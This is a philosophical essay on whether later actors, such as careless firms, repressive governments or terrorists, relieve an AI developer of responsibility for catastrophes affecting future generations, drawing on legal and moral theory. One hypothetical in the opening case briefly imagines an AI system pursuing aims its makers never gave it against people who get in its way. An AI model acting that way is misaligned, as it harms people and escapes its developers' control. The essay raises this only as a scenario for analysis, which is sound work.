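# Intervening Agents Between AI Developers and Harm to Future Generations

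## The question and the concepts it needs

When an act leads to harm only because someone else later chooses to act, philosophers and lawyers call that second person an intervening agent. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long asked how responsible the first person remains for the harm. The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a company that builds a powerful model today will seldom be the last to decide what happens with it. Other companies will modify the model, governments will buy it, criminals will look for ways to use it, and the model may act in ways its makers did not intend. If a catastrophe follows decades later, many of its victims may not have been born when the company made its choices.

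Take an invented case. Firm A develops a powerful general-purpose AI model now, together with a new method for training such models. Ten years later Firm B takes over both and extends them. In 2080 a system descended from this work figures in a catastrophe that harms a great many people born after 2060. What happens at the last link can vary:

- Firm B is careless. It skips safety tests to get its product out early, and a fault that the tests would have caught causes the disaster.
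- A repressive government uses the system to crush and starve part of its own population.
- A terrorist uses it to design a weapon.
- The AI system pursues aims of its own, which neither firm gave it, and people get in its way.

Companies like Firm B already exist. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that companies that modify someone else's model can make it more capable or weaken its safety features, and that rules aimed only at the original developer can then fail. The last links are also plausible. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the following five years. The five rated most severe included competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, the centralization of power, AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks,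 and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave an average probability of 21.5 percent that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. Because these estimates only run to 2030, they are evidence that such links are plausible but hardly any evidence about 2080.

We assume that acts done today can harm people who do not exist yet. Some philosophers doubt this when the same act also determines who is born. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this puzzle.

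### What makes someone an intervening agent

The philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward offers a definition precise enough to test against Firm A. According to Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, a second person's agency comes between a first person's act and a harm when three conditions hold:

1. The first act significantly raises the probability that the second person will voluntarily do something that causes the harm.
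2. Without the first act, the second person would not have done it and the harm would not have occurred.
3. The first person knows both of these things, or is in a position to know them.

In a case called Race, one person lends a car to another, knowing that the borrower plans to enter an illegal drag race. During the race, the borrower hits a pedestrian. The lender did not hit anyone, but the injury would not have happened without the loan. An agent need not know what the other person will do, though. In Bulldozer 1, a construction worker negligently leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. The worker did not foresee the vandal but was in a position to, which is enough to meet the third condition.

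Bulldozer 2 also involves a negligent worker, but no vandal. The worker forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when gales are due, and the wind pushes the machine backward into somebody's property. The damage could be the same in both cases, so if an intervening agent makes a difference in itself, that difference has to show up between the case with the vandal and the case with the wind.

Bazargan-Forward thinks that it does, because the vandal, unlike the wind, wrongs the worker as well as the owner of the property. He makes use of the worker's mistake and so turns him into someone who owes compensation. That is a reason to judge the vandal more harshly. Bazargan-Forward leaves unresolved whether the worker deserves to be judged more leniently than he would be in the gale, which is the question that matters most to Firm A.

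Firm A does not clearly fit the definition. The second condition fails if the catastrophe would have happened without Firm A, as it might have if a rival would have released much the same model a few months later. Bazargan-Forward sets such cases aside, and the running example does so too for now by assuming that there would have been no catastrophe without Firm A's model. The third condition depends on what a company can be in a position to know about events more than fifty years away. The word "voluntarily" in the first condition is hard to apply to the fourth version of the story, since it is far from obvious that an AI system does anything voluntarily.

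The first condition rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose Firm A's release raises the chance that Firm B builds a dangerous successor by 40 percentage points, and that such a successor raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 points. Firm A has then added 4 points of risk and Firm B 10. But the upstream agent, the one who acts earlier, does not always take the smaller risk. Bazargan-Forward gives a counterexample in which an act has a 95 percent chance of leading one person to do something that is 95 percent likely to cause harm, and a 5 percent chance of leading another person to do something that is only 5 percent likely to cause harm. The first route alone carries a risk of about 90 percent. If the second person ends up acting and the harm occurs, the upstream agent ran a far greater risk than the downstream one did. A developer whose model goes out to thousands of companies could be in that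 position, even if each company adds only a little danger.

People also use the phrase "intervening agent" in a second sense, which the philosopher Helen Frowe separates from the first with a wartime case called Bomb. One person designs a bomb, another builds it, and a British airman drops it on a German factory. A German airman then bombs a British factory in retaliation. The designer and the builder gave the British airman the means to act, whereas he triggered the German raid only by provoking it. Frowe treats supplying means and triggering as morally distinct, and the distinction also applies to AI developers. Firm A hands Firm B a model and a method. If Firm A's announcement had merely alarmed a foreign government into starting a crash program with the government's own technology, Firm A would have triggered that program without supplying it. (Bazargan-Forward's conditions are broader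 here, since they also cover someone who draws another person's attention to reasons for acting.) In all four versions of the running example, Firm A supplies means.

Some AI catastrophes would have no identifiable last agent. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. Its first category covers harms for which no one in particular is primarily responsible. One example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. The running example does have an identifiable last agent, which makes it easier to reason about but probably also slightly favors the idea that one party is obviously to blame.

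### Doing harm and allowing it

Part of the question is what kind of wrong Firm A might have committed. Ethicists commonly distinguish doing harm (bringing it about by one's own action) from allowing harm (failing to prevent it when one could have). The standard illustration comes from James Rachels, whose 1975 cases open the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. In the first case, Smith does harm by drowning his young cousin in the bathtub. In the second, Jones comes in planning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and allows harm by leaving him there.

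Rachels meant the pair to show that the distinction carries no moral weight of its own, because Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Many ethicists agree about Jones but reject the conclusion. Warren Quinn argued that the distinction concerns how much it takes to *justify* an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. He pointed out that it takes less to justify police officers entering your home against your will than ordinary citizens doing so, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Likewise, an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die might be equally bad, even though it takes much more to justify the killing.

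Philippa Foot argued that doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it because rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to be helped. Quinn tried to explain why they are stronger. If others could injure you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, he argued, your body would not really be yours but the community's, to use as it saw fit. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not which ones. For all Quinn had said, they might be rights over the top half of the body. Fiona Woollard has more recently tried to fill that gap. On her account, when someone does harm, a sequence runs all the way from their conduct to something that belongs to the victim, and so intrudes on it. A general duty to prevent harm would also intrude, by putting the helper's own body and belongings at everyone else's disposal. Woollard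 argues that for anything to be truly ours, we need protection from both. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, reject all of these arguments.

If Firm A did harm to the people of 2080, even large profits and useful products are unlikely to justify what it did. It has more room for excuses if it merely allowed the harm. Neither label fits well. Firm A clearly acted when it trained a model and passed it on, unlike Jones, who stood by the bath. Yet in every version of the story, what Firm A did would have hurt no one in 2080 without some further choice or failing downstream.

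### Cause, blame and debt

"Firm A was responsible" can mean several things, and arguments about AI developers often slide from one to another.

Calling Firm A responsible can mean that it was a cause of the catastrophe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket, which is responsible in this sense for a car breaking down, although nobody blames it. The running example stipulates that the catastrophe would not have happened without Firm A's model, so Firm A is a cause on theories that define causes by what would have happened otherwise. Some theories require more, such as a physical process that carries something from cause to effect, and on those the answer is less clear.

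Calling Firm A responsible can also mean that it is to blame. People who say that the captain was responsible for a shipwreck know that the weather and the rocks contributed, but they mean that the captain should answer for it. Blame in this sense depends on what Firm A knew, what it could have found out and what choice it had.

People ordinarily distinguish causation from blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which a user orders an AI system to hack bank accounts. The developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants rated the user and the developer about equally as causes, with no statistically significant difference, but blamed the user significantly more. They thought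 the developer was better placed to foresee the outcome. These are lay reactions to a theft and cannot settle who was at fault, but they suggest that people assign a malicious user at the end of the chain a larger share of the blame than of the causation.

The remaining question is what Firm A should do or pay to prevent the harm or make up for it. Bazargan-Forward reserves the word "accountable" for this: you are accountable for a harm if others may impose burdens on you, to prevent it or to compensate the victims, without wronging you. If the vandal in Bulldozer 1 gets away, the owner of the wrecked property can bill the careless worker. In *Distributing Responsibility*, Tadros (2020) notes the widespread view that responsibility affects the fairness of punishment, compensation and defensive force. There is no reason to assume that it affects all three equally, and a firm that deserves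 no punishment might still owe money.

Long delays make this third question harder. Bazargan-Forward imagines a dealer who sells a rifle to a buyer he suspects of bad intentions. The buyer, an assassin, misses her target and kills a bystander who leaves behind no estate and no one with a claim to compensation. The dealer would be liable if there were anyone to compensate. Since there isn't, making him pay would achieve nothing, so his liability is only potential. Firm A may well face the reverse problem. In 2080 there will be victims to compensate, but the firm may be long gone and its founders dead. The firm can therefore help those people mainly by acting beforehand, through testing, restraint or setting money aside.

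Saeri and colleagues mainly address this forward-looking question when they report that their panel assigned the highest responsibility for addressing AI risks to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. They asked who is able to act, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An expert could rate developers highest on all three and still blame the terrorist for an attack.

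### Three ways an intervening agent might help Firm A

Firm A would be relieved of responsibility most completely if the later choice broke the causal chain. The terrorist, for example, would then be responsible for the catastrophe, and Firm A would be about as responsible for it as any outsider. The best-known legal version of this idea is H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's voluntary intervention principle, under which the first person is relieved of responsibility by the free, deliberate and informed act of a second person who intends the harm or recklessly risks it. Firm A might still be blameworthy even if the chain were broken. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong, and the same could be true of a firm that released a model it knew to be dangerous.

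A more modest possibility is that an intervening agent reduces the earlier agent's responsibility without eliminating it. Bazargan-Forward compares this common intuition to a resistor in an electrical circuit. The comparison raises the question of whether two intervening agents reduce responsibility more than one, since in three of the four versions Firm B stands between Firm A and whoever, or whatever, acts last. It could also wrongly suggest that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided among the parties. Holding Firm A partly responsible for what the terrorist did does not reduce the terrorist's own responsibility.

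Finally, the later choice might leave Firm A responsible for enabling harm rather than doing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place enabling harm between doing and allowing it. This would change how much delay, extra testing or lost sales Firm A should have been willing to accept to prevent the catastrophe.

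## Whether a later agent's free choice breaks the causal chain

Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) tries to explain how courts separate the causes of a harm from its other necessary conditions. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but a court would not treat the oxygen as a cause. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes their answer, which is that courts rely on distinctions people already make in everyday causal judgments. One such distinction concerns other people's choices. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, a stranger pours petrol on the flames just as they are about to go out, and the forest burns down. Most people would say the stranger caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

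### What the principle requires

The voluntary intervention principle makes this judgment a rule about criminal responsibility. It applies only if the second person makes a free, deliberate and informed choice and either intends the harm or recklessly risks it. The second person must also not be "acting in concert with the first", in the wording that Bazargan-Forward quotes.

Someone who acts under threat does not act freely. If a robber points a gun at a bank manager and she opens the vault, her choice does not excuse the robber. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore adds that English and American courts also discount choices made out of natural necessity or legal duty, and choices by people who are very young, insane or very drunk.

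Suppose someone tosses a lit firework into a crowd and a startled bystander bats it into another person's face. The bystander's reflex is not deliberate, so the person who threw the firework still caused the injury. A nurse who injects a patient with what she takes to be a painkiller acts deliberately but is not informed, so the poisoner who swapped the vials is still a murderer.

Under the condition about acting in concert, an accomplice's free choice does not break the causal chain. In *Accomplice Liability*, Capps (2020) imagines that Alice pays Peter to slip Violet's wallet into Alice's purse while Alice distracts Violet. Peter acts freely and knows what he is doing, but his choice does not relieve Alice of responsibility, because it was part of their plan.

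Under the remaining condition, carelessness by the later person does not break the causal chain. Moore summarizes the case law as usually requiring that person to bring about the harm intentionally, or sometimes recklessly, "but not merely negligently". If a surgeon carelessly botches an operation on a stabbing victim, for example, the attacker can still be guilty of homicide, because the surgeon neither intended the death nor was reckless about it.

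### The careless firm, the government and the terrorist

The principle does not help Firm A in the version of the running example where Firm B is merely careless. Firm B freely skips the safety tests, but it does not want a catastrophe and is not obviously reckless. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a company that never considered what the tests might find is not conscious of the risk.

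If instead Firm B's engineers had warned of a disaster and its managers had released the system anyway, Firm B would be reckless, and its choice might break the causal chain. It is odd that Firm A would be better off because Firm B behaved worse, since Firm A did the same thing and knew the same amount in both cases.

The repressive government fits the principle fairly well. The officials who operate the system might say that they were following orders, but the leaders who gave the orders acted freely, knew what they were doing and meant to crush and starve part of the population. Firm A might still be responsible if it had tailored the system to the government's plans, because the two might then have been acting in concert. It might also be responsible if famine spread to a neighboring country that the leaders did not intend to harm, unless it could show that the leaders were reckless about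 that harm.

The terrorist fits the principle best. Nobody forces him to build a weapon, he understands what it does, he has no arrangement with either firm, and he wants people to die. If the principle is sound, his choice relieves everyone earlier in the causal chain of responsibility for the harm, including Firm B, however poorly it guarded the system. This raises the question of why a free choice should have this effect when a gale does not.

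### Why a free choice might break the chain

One reason is that people ordinarily talk this way, as the forest fire example suggests. Hart and Honoré's theory rests on how people ordinarily assign causes, but those judgments are less uniform than the theory requires. Carro and Lagnado's participants did not single out the malicious user as the cause of the hacking, although the user's act met every condition of the principle.

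The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish wrote in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that in criminal law "voluntary actions cannot be said to be caused". Suppose a worker leaves the key in a bulldozer and a vandal uses it to do damage. If wind had moved the bulldozer, physical forces would have left no alternative, but the vandal could choose whether to climb into the cab, even with a key, an opportunity and a grudge. If nothing causes his decision, the worker did not cause it, and so did not cause the damage that followed.

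Kadish gave this argument but, as Capps points out, withheld judgment on its merits. In a later article, *Reckless Complicity* (1997), Kadish observed that people do not treat recklessness about another person's conduct as equivalent to recklessness about a natural event. He called this an ingrained view of the world and admitted, as Bazargan-Forward notes, that its origin is "a bit mysterious".

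The British lawyer Glanville Williams held much the same view but was more explicit about what kind of claim it was. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (du Bois-Pedain, 2021) reports that Williams accepted that human behavior has causes and that scientists can study them. He insisted only that, when assigning responsibility, we should treat a person's will as the prime cause of their acts. On this reading, the physical chain of causes remains unbroken, but we stop tracing it at the last free agent because we regard people as the source of their own acts. That avoids conflict with science, but Williams still needs a moral argument for stopping there.

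In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), which appears in Nino's anthology *Rights* (1992), the philosopher Alan Gewirth imagines terrorists who threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a young lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by her son, and no consequences, however bad, can justify violating it. But thousands of people may die if he refuses, and they have rights to life as well. Gewirth therefore has to show that Abrams would not violate their rights by refusing.

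He finds some familiar ways of doing this inadequate. Abrams does not intend the deaths in the city, but industrialists who poison the environment do not intend the resulting deaths either, and they are still responsible because they have good reason to believe that people will die. Abrams also only lets the residents die, but someone who could save a drowning man by throwing him a rope has a duty to throw it.

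Gewirth argues that the principle of the intervening action clears Abrams. Suppose one person's action or inaction leads to a harm only through what a second person does. If the second person knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or produces it recklessly, the first is not morally responsible for it. Gewirth's reason is that the second person's action is the more direct cause and, unlike the first person's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs. He also gives the real example of Martin Luther King Jr., whom critics blamed for riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. On Gewirth's principle, the blame belonged to King's opponents, whose violence produced the riots and deaths.

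Gewirth's principle is broader than Hart and Honoré's because it covers moral responsibility as well as crime. Firm A would be in the position of the polluters if Firm B were careless, and of Abrams if the last agent were a terrorist.

The comparison with Abrams is a poor one, though, because Abrams refuses to do something monstrous and King was exercising his rights, so neither did anything wrong. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests whether this explains our reaction by making the terrorists' demand much less important. If they demand that Abrams wear a silly hat and he refuses out of embarrassment, they still choose freely to destroy the city, so the principle still clears him completely, which is hard to believe.

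Green also tests the principle by asking what happens if Abrams gives in. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, the principle would apparently make him completely responsible for his mother's death. No one's choice comes between the torture and the death, so the threat that drove him to it seems not to reduce his responsibility.

Firm A most resembles whoever supplied the terrorists in Gewirth's story with their weapons, not Abrams. Taken literally, the principle absolves that supplier too. Gewirth's appeal to sufficiency does not help here. The terrorists' decision was enough to destroy the city only because they already had the bombs, just as the terrorist of 2080 can do what he does only because Firm A's model came first.

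### Free choices as ordinary causes

In *The Metaphysics of Causal Intervention* (2000), Moore argues against Hart and Honoré that free choices have causes and effects as other events do. Daily life is difficult to describe in any other way. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, gives the example of asking a stranger for directions to the station. If she tells you the way, your question presumably caused her answer, even though she was free to walk on.

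Hart and Honoré's principle also has an internal problem. A company that skips safety tests out of carelessness chooses just as freely as a terrorist who builds a weapon. If free choices broke causal chains because nothing causes free choices, the careless company would break the chain too. The principle treats the two differently because the terrorist is more culpable, but culpability concerns blame rather than causation.

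Some philosophers doubt that metaphysics can settle these questions. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, concludes that Moore's account of causation produces counterintuitive results. But Alexander also does not think that causing harm affects how much punishment a person deserves. If he is right, Firm A would deserve no less punishment even if a later agent's free choice broke the causal chain.

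Court decisions are also hard to reconcile with the principle. English law applies it most strongly in *Kennedy (No 2)*, in which a man supplied heroin to a drug user who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the victim had made a voluntary and informed decision. du Bois-Pedain finds it strange to treat an addict craving his next fix as a model of free choice. She contrasts *Blaue*, in which a stabbing victim refused a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. The refusal was far more considered, but it did not break the causal chain. In another case, a police officer fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a human shield. The officer's act was voluntary enough to make him liable for negligence in a civil court, yet it did not relieve the suspect of responsibility for the death.

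*Wallace* is especially useful here because so much time passed between the attack and the death. A woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover. He spent six months in a coma and woke permanently disfigured and in constant pain. Eventually he moved to Belgium, where doctors judged him to be of sound mind and ended his life at his request. The trial judge threw out the murder charge. The Court of Appeal restored it and told the judge to ask the jury whether it had been reasonably foreseeable, at the time of the attack, that the victim would commit suicide as a result of his injuries.

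The judges asked what the attacker could have foreseen, and did not treat a free, deliberate and informed decision as decisive. The jury did not find that she had caused the death, but she received a life sentence for the attack itself, with a minimum term of 12 years.

### Stringer and Omar

Blomberg argues most directly against the idea that a later person's free choice clears the earlier person of responsibility. In Blomberg's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, whose death Omar believes was an accident. From what he knows of Omar, Stringer judges that there is an 80 percent chance Omar will kill Mouzone if he learns the truth. Stringer tells him. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead.

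In a second case there is no Omar. Stringer aims a gun at Mouzone himself, with the same 80 percent chance of killing him, and pulls the trigger. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing in the first case as in the second. The argument runs as follows:

1. All that Stringer directly controls in either case is a decision or a movement of his own body. He speaks, or he bends his finger. What happens next is out of his hands.
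2. We are nonetheless responsible for the results of our acts when we intended and foresaw them and they came about in roughly the way we expected.
3. Mouzone's death is such a result in both cases.
4. Stringer is therefore responsible for the killing in both, and since he acted out of the same ill will, he is fully blameworthy for it in both.

Blomberg calls Stringer "fully" blameworthy, meaning that he has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the badness of what he intended and foresaw. This doesn't make Stringer solely blameworthy, since Omar is fully blameworthy too.

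The second step assumes that we can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Blomberg openly assumes this without defending it. Some philosophers deny it, but they would also have to say that when Stringer shoots and kills Mouzone with his own gun, Stringer is to blame only for trying to kill him, not for his death. Their view therefore gives no reason to treat Omar's choice as special.

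Someone might object that Omar's decision was free only if Stringer did not cause it. Blomberg answers with another case, in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar, who has the antidote, decides not to use it. It was up to Omar whether the poison would kill Mouzone, but the poison still killed him. Similarly, Stringer's words can be among the causes of a killing even if it was up to Omar whether they led to one.

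Blomberg also asks us to imagine that Stringer had lied, and framed an innocent Mouzone for murder. Many people would then hold Stringer responsible for what Omar did. Yet Stringer could predict Omar's reaction just as well when he told the truth. The lie might give Omar a partial excuse, and it is tempting to think that this leaves more of the blame for Stringer. Blomberg replies that this mistakes blame for a fixed quantity. He credits Michael Zimmerman, among others, with this criticism, and cites the same article, *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), when he argues that what matters is whether the first person could foresee the result, not how directly it came about. (Whether an intervening agent reduces responsibility by some degree is a further question.)

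On this view, long delays do not matter in themselves either. Blomberg borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele about a supremely intelligent being named Diana, who creates a human embryo because she has worked out what the resulting person will choose to do thirty years later. If that choice is to kill someone, Diana is responsible for the killing, even though the slightest change in circumstances would have prevented it, because she knew there would be no such change.

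The argument is much weaker when applied to AI developers. Firm A knows nothing close to what Diana knows. It also does not want anyone to die in 2080, whereas Stringer told Omar the truth to get Mouzone killed. Stringer is *fully* blameworthy because of that intent, so his case does not carry over to Firm A.

Blomberg does make a weaker claim that could apply to developers. He finds it plausible, though he does not argue for it at length, that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's intentional wrong is partly to blame for that wrong. How much Firm A was to blame for would then depend on what it foresaw or should have foreseen. Blomberg says that if Omar had killed with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality would not count against Stringer. Likewise, a firm that expected criminals to use its model for fraud would not automatically be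 to blame for a massacre.

### Why the law needs accomplices

Defenders of the principle have had to address an embarrassing consequence. If Alice did not cause the theft of Violet's wallet because Peter freely chose to take it, then it seems that Alice did not steal anything, even though she planned the theft, paid for it and kept the wallet. Yet she would be a thief if she had programmed a drone to take it instead.

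According to Kadish, this is why criminal law has a separate category of accomplice. On the standard view, as Capps describes it, a person can be guilty of a crime either by committing it or by aiding or abetting someone else who does. Alice did not commit the theft, or cause it in the legal sense, because Peter's voluntary act comes between her and the loss of the wallet. She is still guilty of it because she helped him.

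Both Moore and Capps think the two categories are a mistake. Moore regards the accomplice category as superfluous, because people who help with crimes are among the causes of those crimes. Capps argues that a person can be guilty of a crime only by committing it, and that Alice did commit theft, using Peter as her means. He recalls Elizabeth Anscombe's accusation that President Truman committed massacres by ordering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Her critics disputed the word "massacres", but Capps knows of nobody who seriously replied that Truman was innocent because a pilot had dropped the bombs.

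Everyone in this dispute thinks Alice is guilty. Some say she is guilty because she caused the theft, and deny that Peter's choice broke the causal chain. Others deny that she caused it but hold her guilty on other grounds. Clearing Firm A would therefore require showing both that it did not cause the catastrophe and that there is no other basis for holding it responsible.

This does not make Firm A an accomplice. Some American states require that an accomplice act with the purpose of promoting the crime, and others require that the accomplice know the help will promote it. Firm A had no such purpose, and it could hardly have known in the 2020s about a particular attack in 2080. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish asks whether reckless help, which is closer to what a developer might be accused of, could ever be enough for criminal liability.

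Outside the law, too, people can be responsible for things they did not cause. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes a chemical leak that will lead to an explosion unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Neither worker's failure made a difference, since pressing one button alone would not have prevented the explosion. Sartorio concludes that neither failure caused the explosion by itself. But both workers are responsible for it, because otherwise each one's wrong would excuse the other's. Their joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each worker is responsible for that failure.

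Suppose an AI catastrophe would have been prevented only if Firm A had built in certain safeguards and Firm B had kept them. Firm A never builds them, and Firm B would have removed them to save money. Firm A could truthfully say that its safeguards would have made no difference. On Sartorio's view, Firm A would still be responsible, together with Firm B.

### What is left of the broken chain

Blomberg rejects the principle as a moral claim but allows that something like it could be a good rule for criminal courts. A court judges from the outside and after the fact, usually with poor evidence of how much the first person foresaw. A stranger's intervening choice is often a sign that the first person did not see the harm coming. This would be even more true of a trial held fifty years after Firm A's decisions. But it is a reason for caution in convicting people, and it does not apply where a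 developer's own records show that it foresaw the danger.

The principle also partly fits how we describe what people do. It sounds wrong to say that Firm A killed the terrorist's victims. Blomberg grants that Stringer may not have killed Mouzone, if "kill" rules out acting through someone else's free choice, but he thinks Stringer can still be fully to blame for the killing. So a later agent's free choice may well change the kind of thing Firm A did to the people of 2080, even if it does not break the connection between them.

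## Whether responsibility shrinks with each agent in between

A later agent's choice might reduce Firm A's responsibility even if it does not end it. Many people feel that a factory worker who packs bullets is less responsible than the soldier who fires them, and that whoever mined the lead is less responsible still. In 2019 the philosopher Adam Hosein turned this feeling into a principle in response to Helen Frowe's view that civilians who contribute to an unjust war can be liable to defensive killing, meaning that the war's victims would not wrong them by killing them in self-defense.

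Under Hosein's principle of Weak Intervening Agency, people bear less responsibility for a harm the further they are from it, and this affects what they are liable to. The reduction depends on how many people intervene and how responsible each of them is for their own choice. Someone who acts freely greatly reduces the responsibility of everyone earlier in the chain, while someone who acts under threat hardly reduces it at all. Soldiers, commanders and politicians usually come between a munitions worker and a death in war, and Hosein thinks most of them act freely enough to leave the worker with far less responsibility than the soldier.

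If Hosein is right, Firm A is less responsible for the terrorist's attack than Firm B, and Firm B is less responsible than the terrorist.

Frowe points out that the reduction must already apply when the earlier person acts. Otherwise a woman who makes roadside bombs would be fully responsible on the day she finishes them, because nobody has intervened yet, and would become less responsible as other people bury them and set them off. So Firm A's responsibility would already be reduced on the day it released the model. While still deciding whether to release it, the firm could tell itself that the decision mattered less because other people would have to do wrong before anyone died.

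### Lines, circles and informers

Frowe had already offered two cases against the idea that intervening agents protect earlier contributors. In Gun, a man announces that he is going to kill someone and nags a friend until the friend lends him a gun. In Coercion, a Nazi officer orders the mayor of a captured town to shoot a citizen, and threatens to shoot several others if the mayor refuses. Frowe thinks the intended victims may kill the friend in Gun and the officer in Coercion if nothing else will save them.

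Hosein agrees with her about both cases. Only one person intervenes in Gun, so the friend is just slightly less responsible than the killer. In Coercion, the threat compromises the mayor's choice so badly that the choice hardly counts as an intervention. A principle that reduces responsibility by degrees can accommodate both results.

Frowe then offers a case with a longer chain, Fuel, in which ten people find a tiny fire in a house, about to burn out, and decide to make it a big one. They stand in a line and pass logs to the last person, who throws them on the fire. All ten know that the owner is trapped inside and will die if the fire grows large enough. The owner can save herself only by killing one of the ten, and killing any one would be enough. In Circle, the same ten people have the same knowledge and plan, but they stand around the fire and each throws logs on it directly.

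On Hosein's principle, the person at the far end of the line is much less responsible than the person who throws the logs, because nine others intervene. In Circle nobody intervenes. Nine of the ten could therefore make themselves less responsible for a killing by choosing to stand in a line. Frowe thinks this decisively undermines the principle. Hosein could reply that nine interventions are too few to reduce responsibility that much. But he wants to protect civilians in war, and there may well be fewer than nine choices between a munitions factory and a death.

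A better reply is that the ten people at the fire have a common plan. Perhaps intervening agents reduce responsibility only when people act separately. David Rodin has similarly argued that all soldiers in an army can be liable, including those far from the fighting, because of their "unity of intent" and their place in a chain of command. On this view, a terrorist's intervention could still reduce Firm A's responsibility, because the two have no common plan.

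Frowe answers with a case called Informant. Albert realizes that his neighbors are hiding Beth, a Jewish woman, in their attic, which nobody else suspects. He plans to tell the Nazi authorities, who will send her to a concentration camp to die. Albert will not join the raid and has no control over the people who carry it out. A desk officer will pass on his report, a superior will decide whether to act on it, and others will capture Beth, put her on a train and run the camp. Frowe finds it deeply implausible that Beth would be forbidden to kill Albert to save her own life. Those later choices do not seem to make his betrayal less serious.

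If knowingly playing a part in Beth's death makes Albert a joint perpetrator, workers who knowingly make weapons for an unjust war are joint perpetrators too, and the exception would cover many of the civilians Hosein wants to protect.

Albert is more like Firm A than the people at the fire are, because he supplies something useful and leaves the rest to others. However, he knows who will use his information, what they will do with it, and to whom.

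### From self-defense to blame and compensation

Frowe and Hosein disagree about who is liable to defensive killing in war. Liability depends on whether a person's responsibility passes a threshold, and two people can both pass it without being equally responsible. So although the owner in Fuel may kill any of the ten, it does not follow that all ten are equally to blame.

We can test blame separately by supposing that the owner dies and her family wants to know how to judge the ten. It would be strange to blame the first person in the line less than the last, or less than the same person in Circle. Everyone helped cause a result they all expected, and the fire would have stayed small enough if any one of them had not taken part. This comparison doesn't depend on the rules of self-defense, so Frowe's reasoning seems to apply to blame as well.

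For compensation, suppose instead that the owner escapes but loses her house. The first person in the line would have a poor defense if they said that nine other people handled the logs. They might owe less than if they had burned the house down alone, because nine others can share the cost. But the same is true of the person who threw the logs, so position in the line still makes no difference.

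Fuel and Circle show only that the number of people who acted after Firm A does not by itself reduce its blame. The cases are persuasive because they keep everything the same except where people stand. Firm A and the terrorist also differ in what they want, know and control, and any of these differences could make Firm A much less to blame.

One of Frowe's explanations for the contrary intuition does not carry over to blame or compensation. She suggests that we hesitate to approve of force against distant contributors partly because it may turn out to be unnecessary, for example if the militia that plans to use the roadside bombs is captured first. People assign blame or demand compensation for a harm after it has happened, so they have no such reason to wait.

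### What a contributor must be willing to give up

Adil Haque defends civilians differently, arguing that someone who wrongly breaches a duty is liable to no more harm than they should have been willing to suffer to avoid breaching it. We ought to die rather than kill an innocent person, but Haque thinks we are not required to die to avoid contributing indirectly to a killing that someone else carries out. If so, an indirect contributor is not liable to defensive killing.

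He makes exceptions for control and joint action. The Nazi officer in Coercion is liable because he uses the mayor "like a tool". Someone who drives soldiers to an ambush is also liable, even without firing a shot, because the driver has an integral role in a coordinated operation.

Unlike Hosein's principle, Haque's argument does not depend on the number of intervening agents. A single one lowers how much the contributor must be willing to suffer, and nine more would not lower it further. The Fuel case does not pose a problem for his argument either, because the ten people in it act jointly.

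The Informant case is a problem for Haque because Albert neither controls the Nazis nor takes part in their operation. If Beth may kill him anyway, one of Haque's premises must be false. Either Albert should have been willing to die rather than inform on her, or people can be liable to more than they should have been willing to suffer. Frowe rejects both premises.

Even if Haque is right, his argument does little to excuse Firm A. It establishes at most that contributors do not have to give up their lives. They might still have to accept bankruptcy to avoid contributing to a massacre, and Firm A would have had to give up only time and money, by delaying a release, paying for more tests or losing customers.

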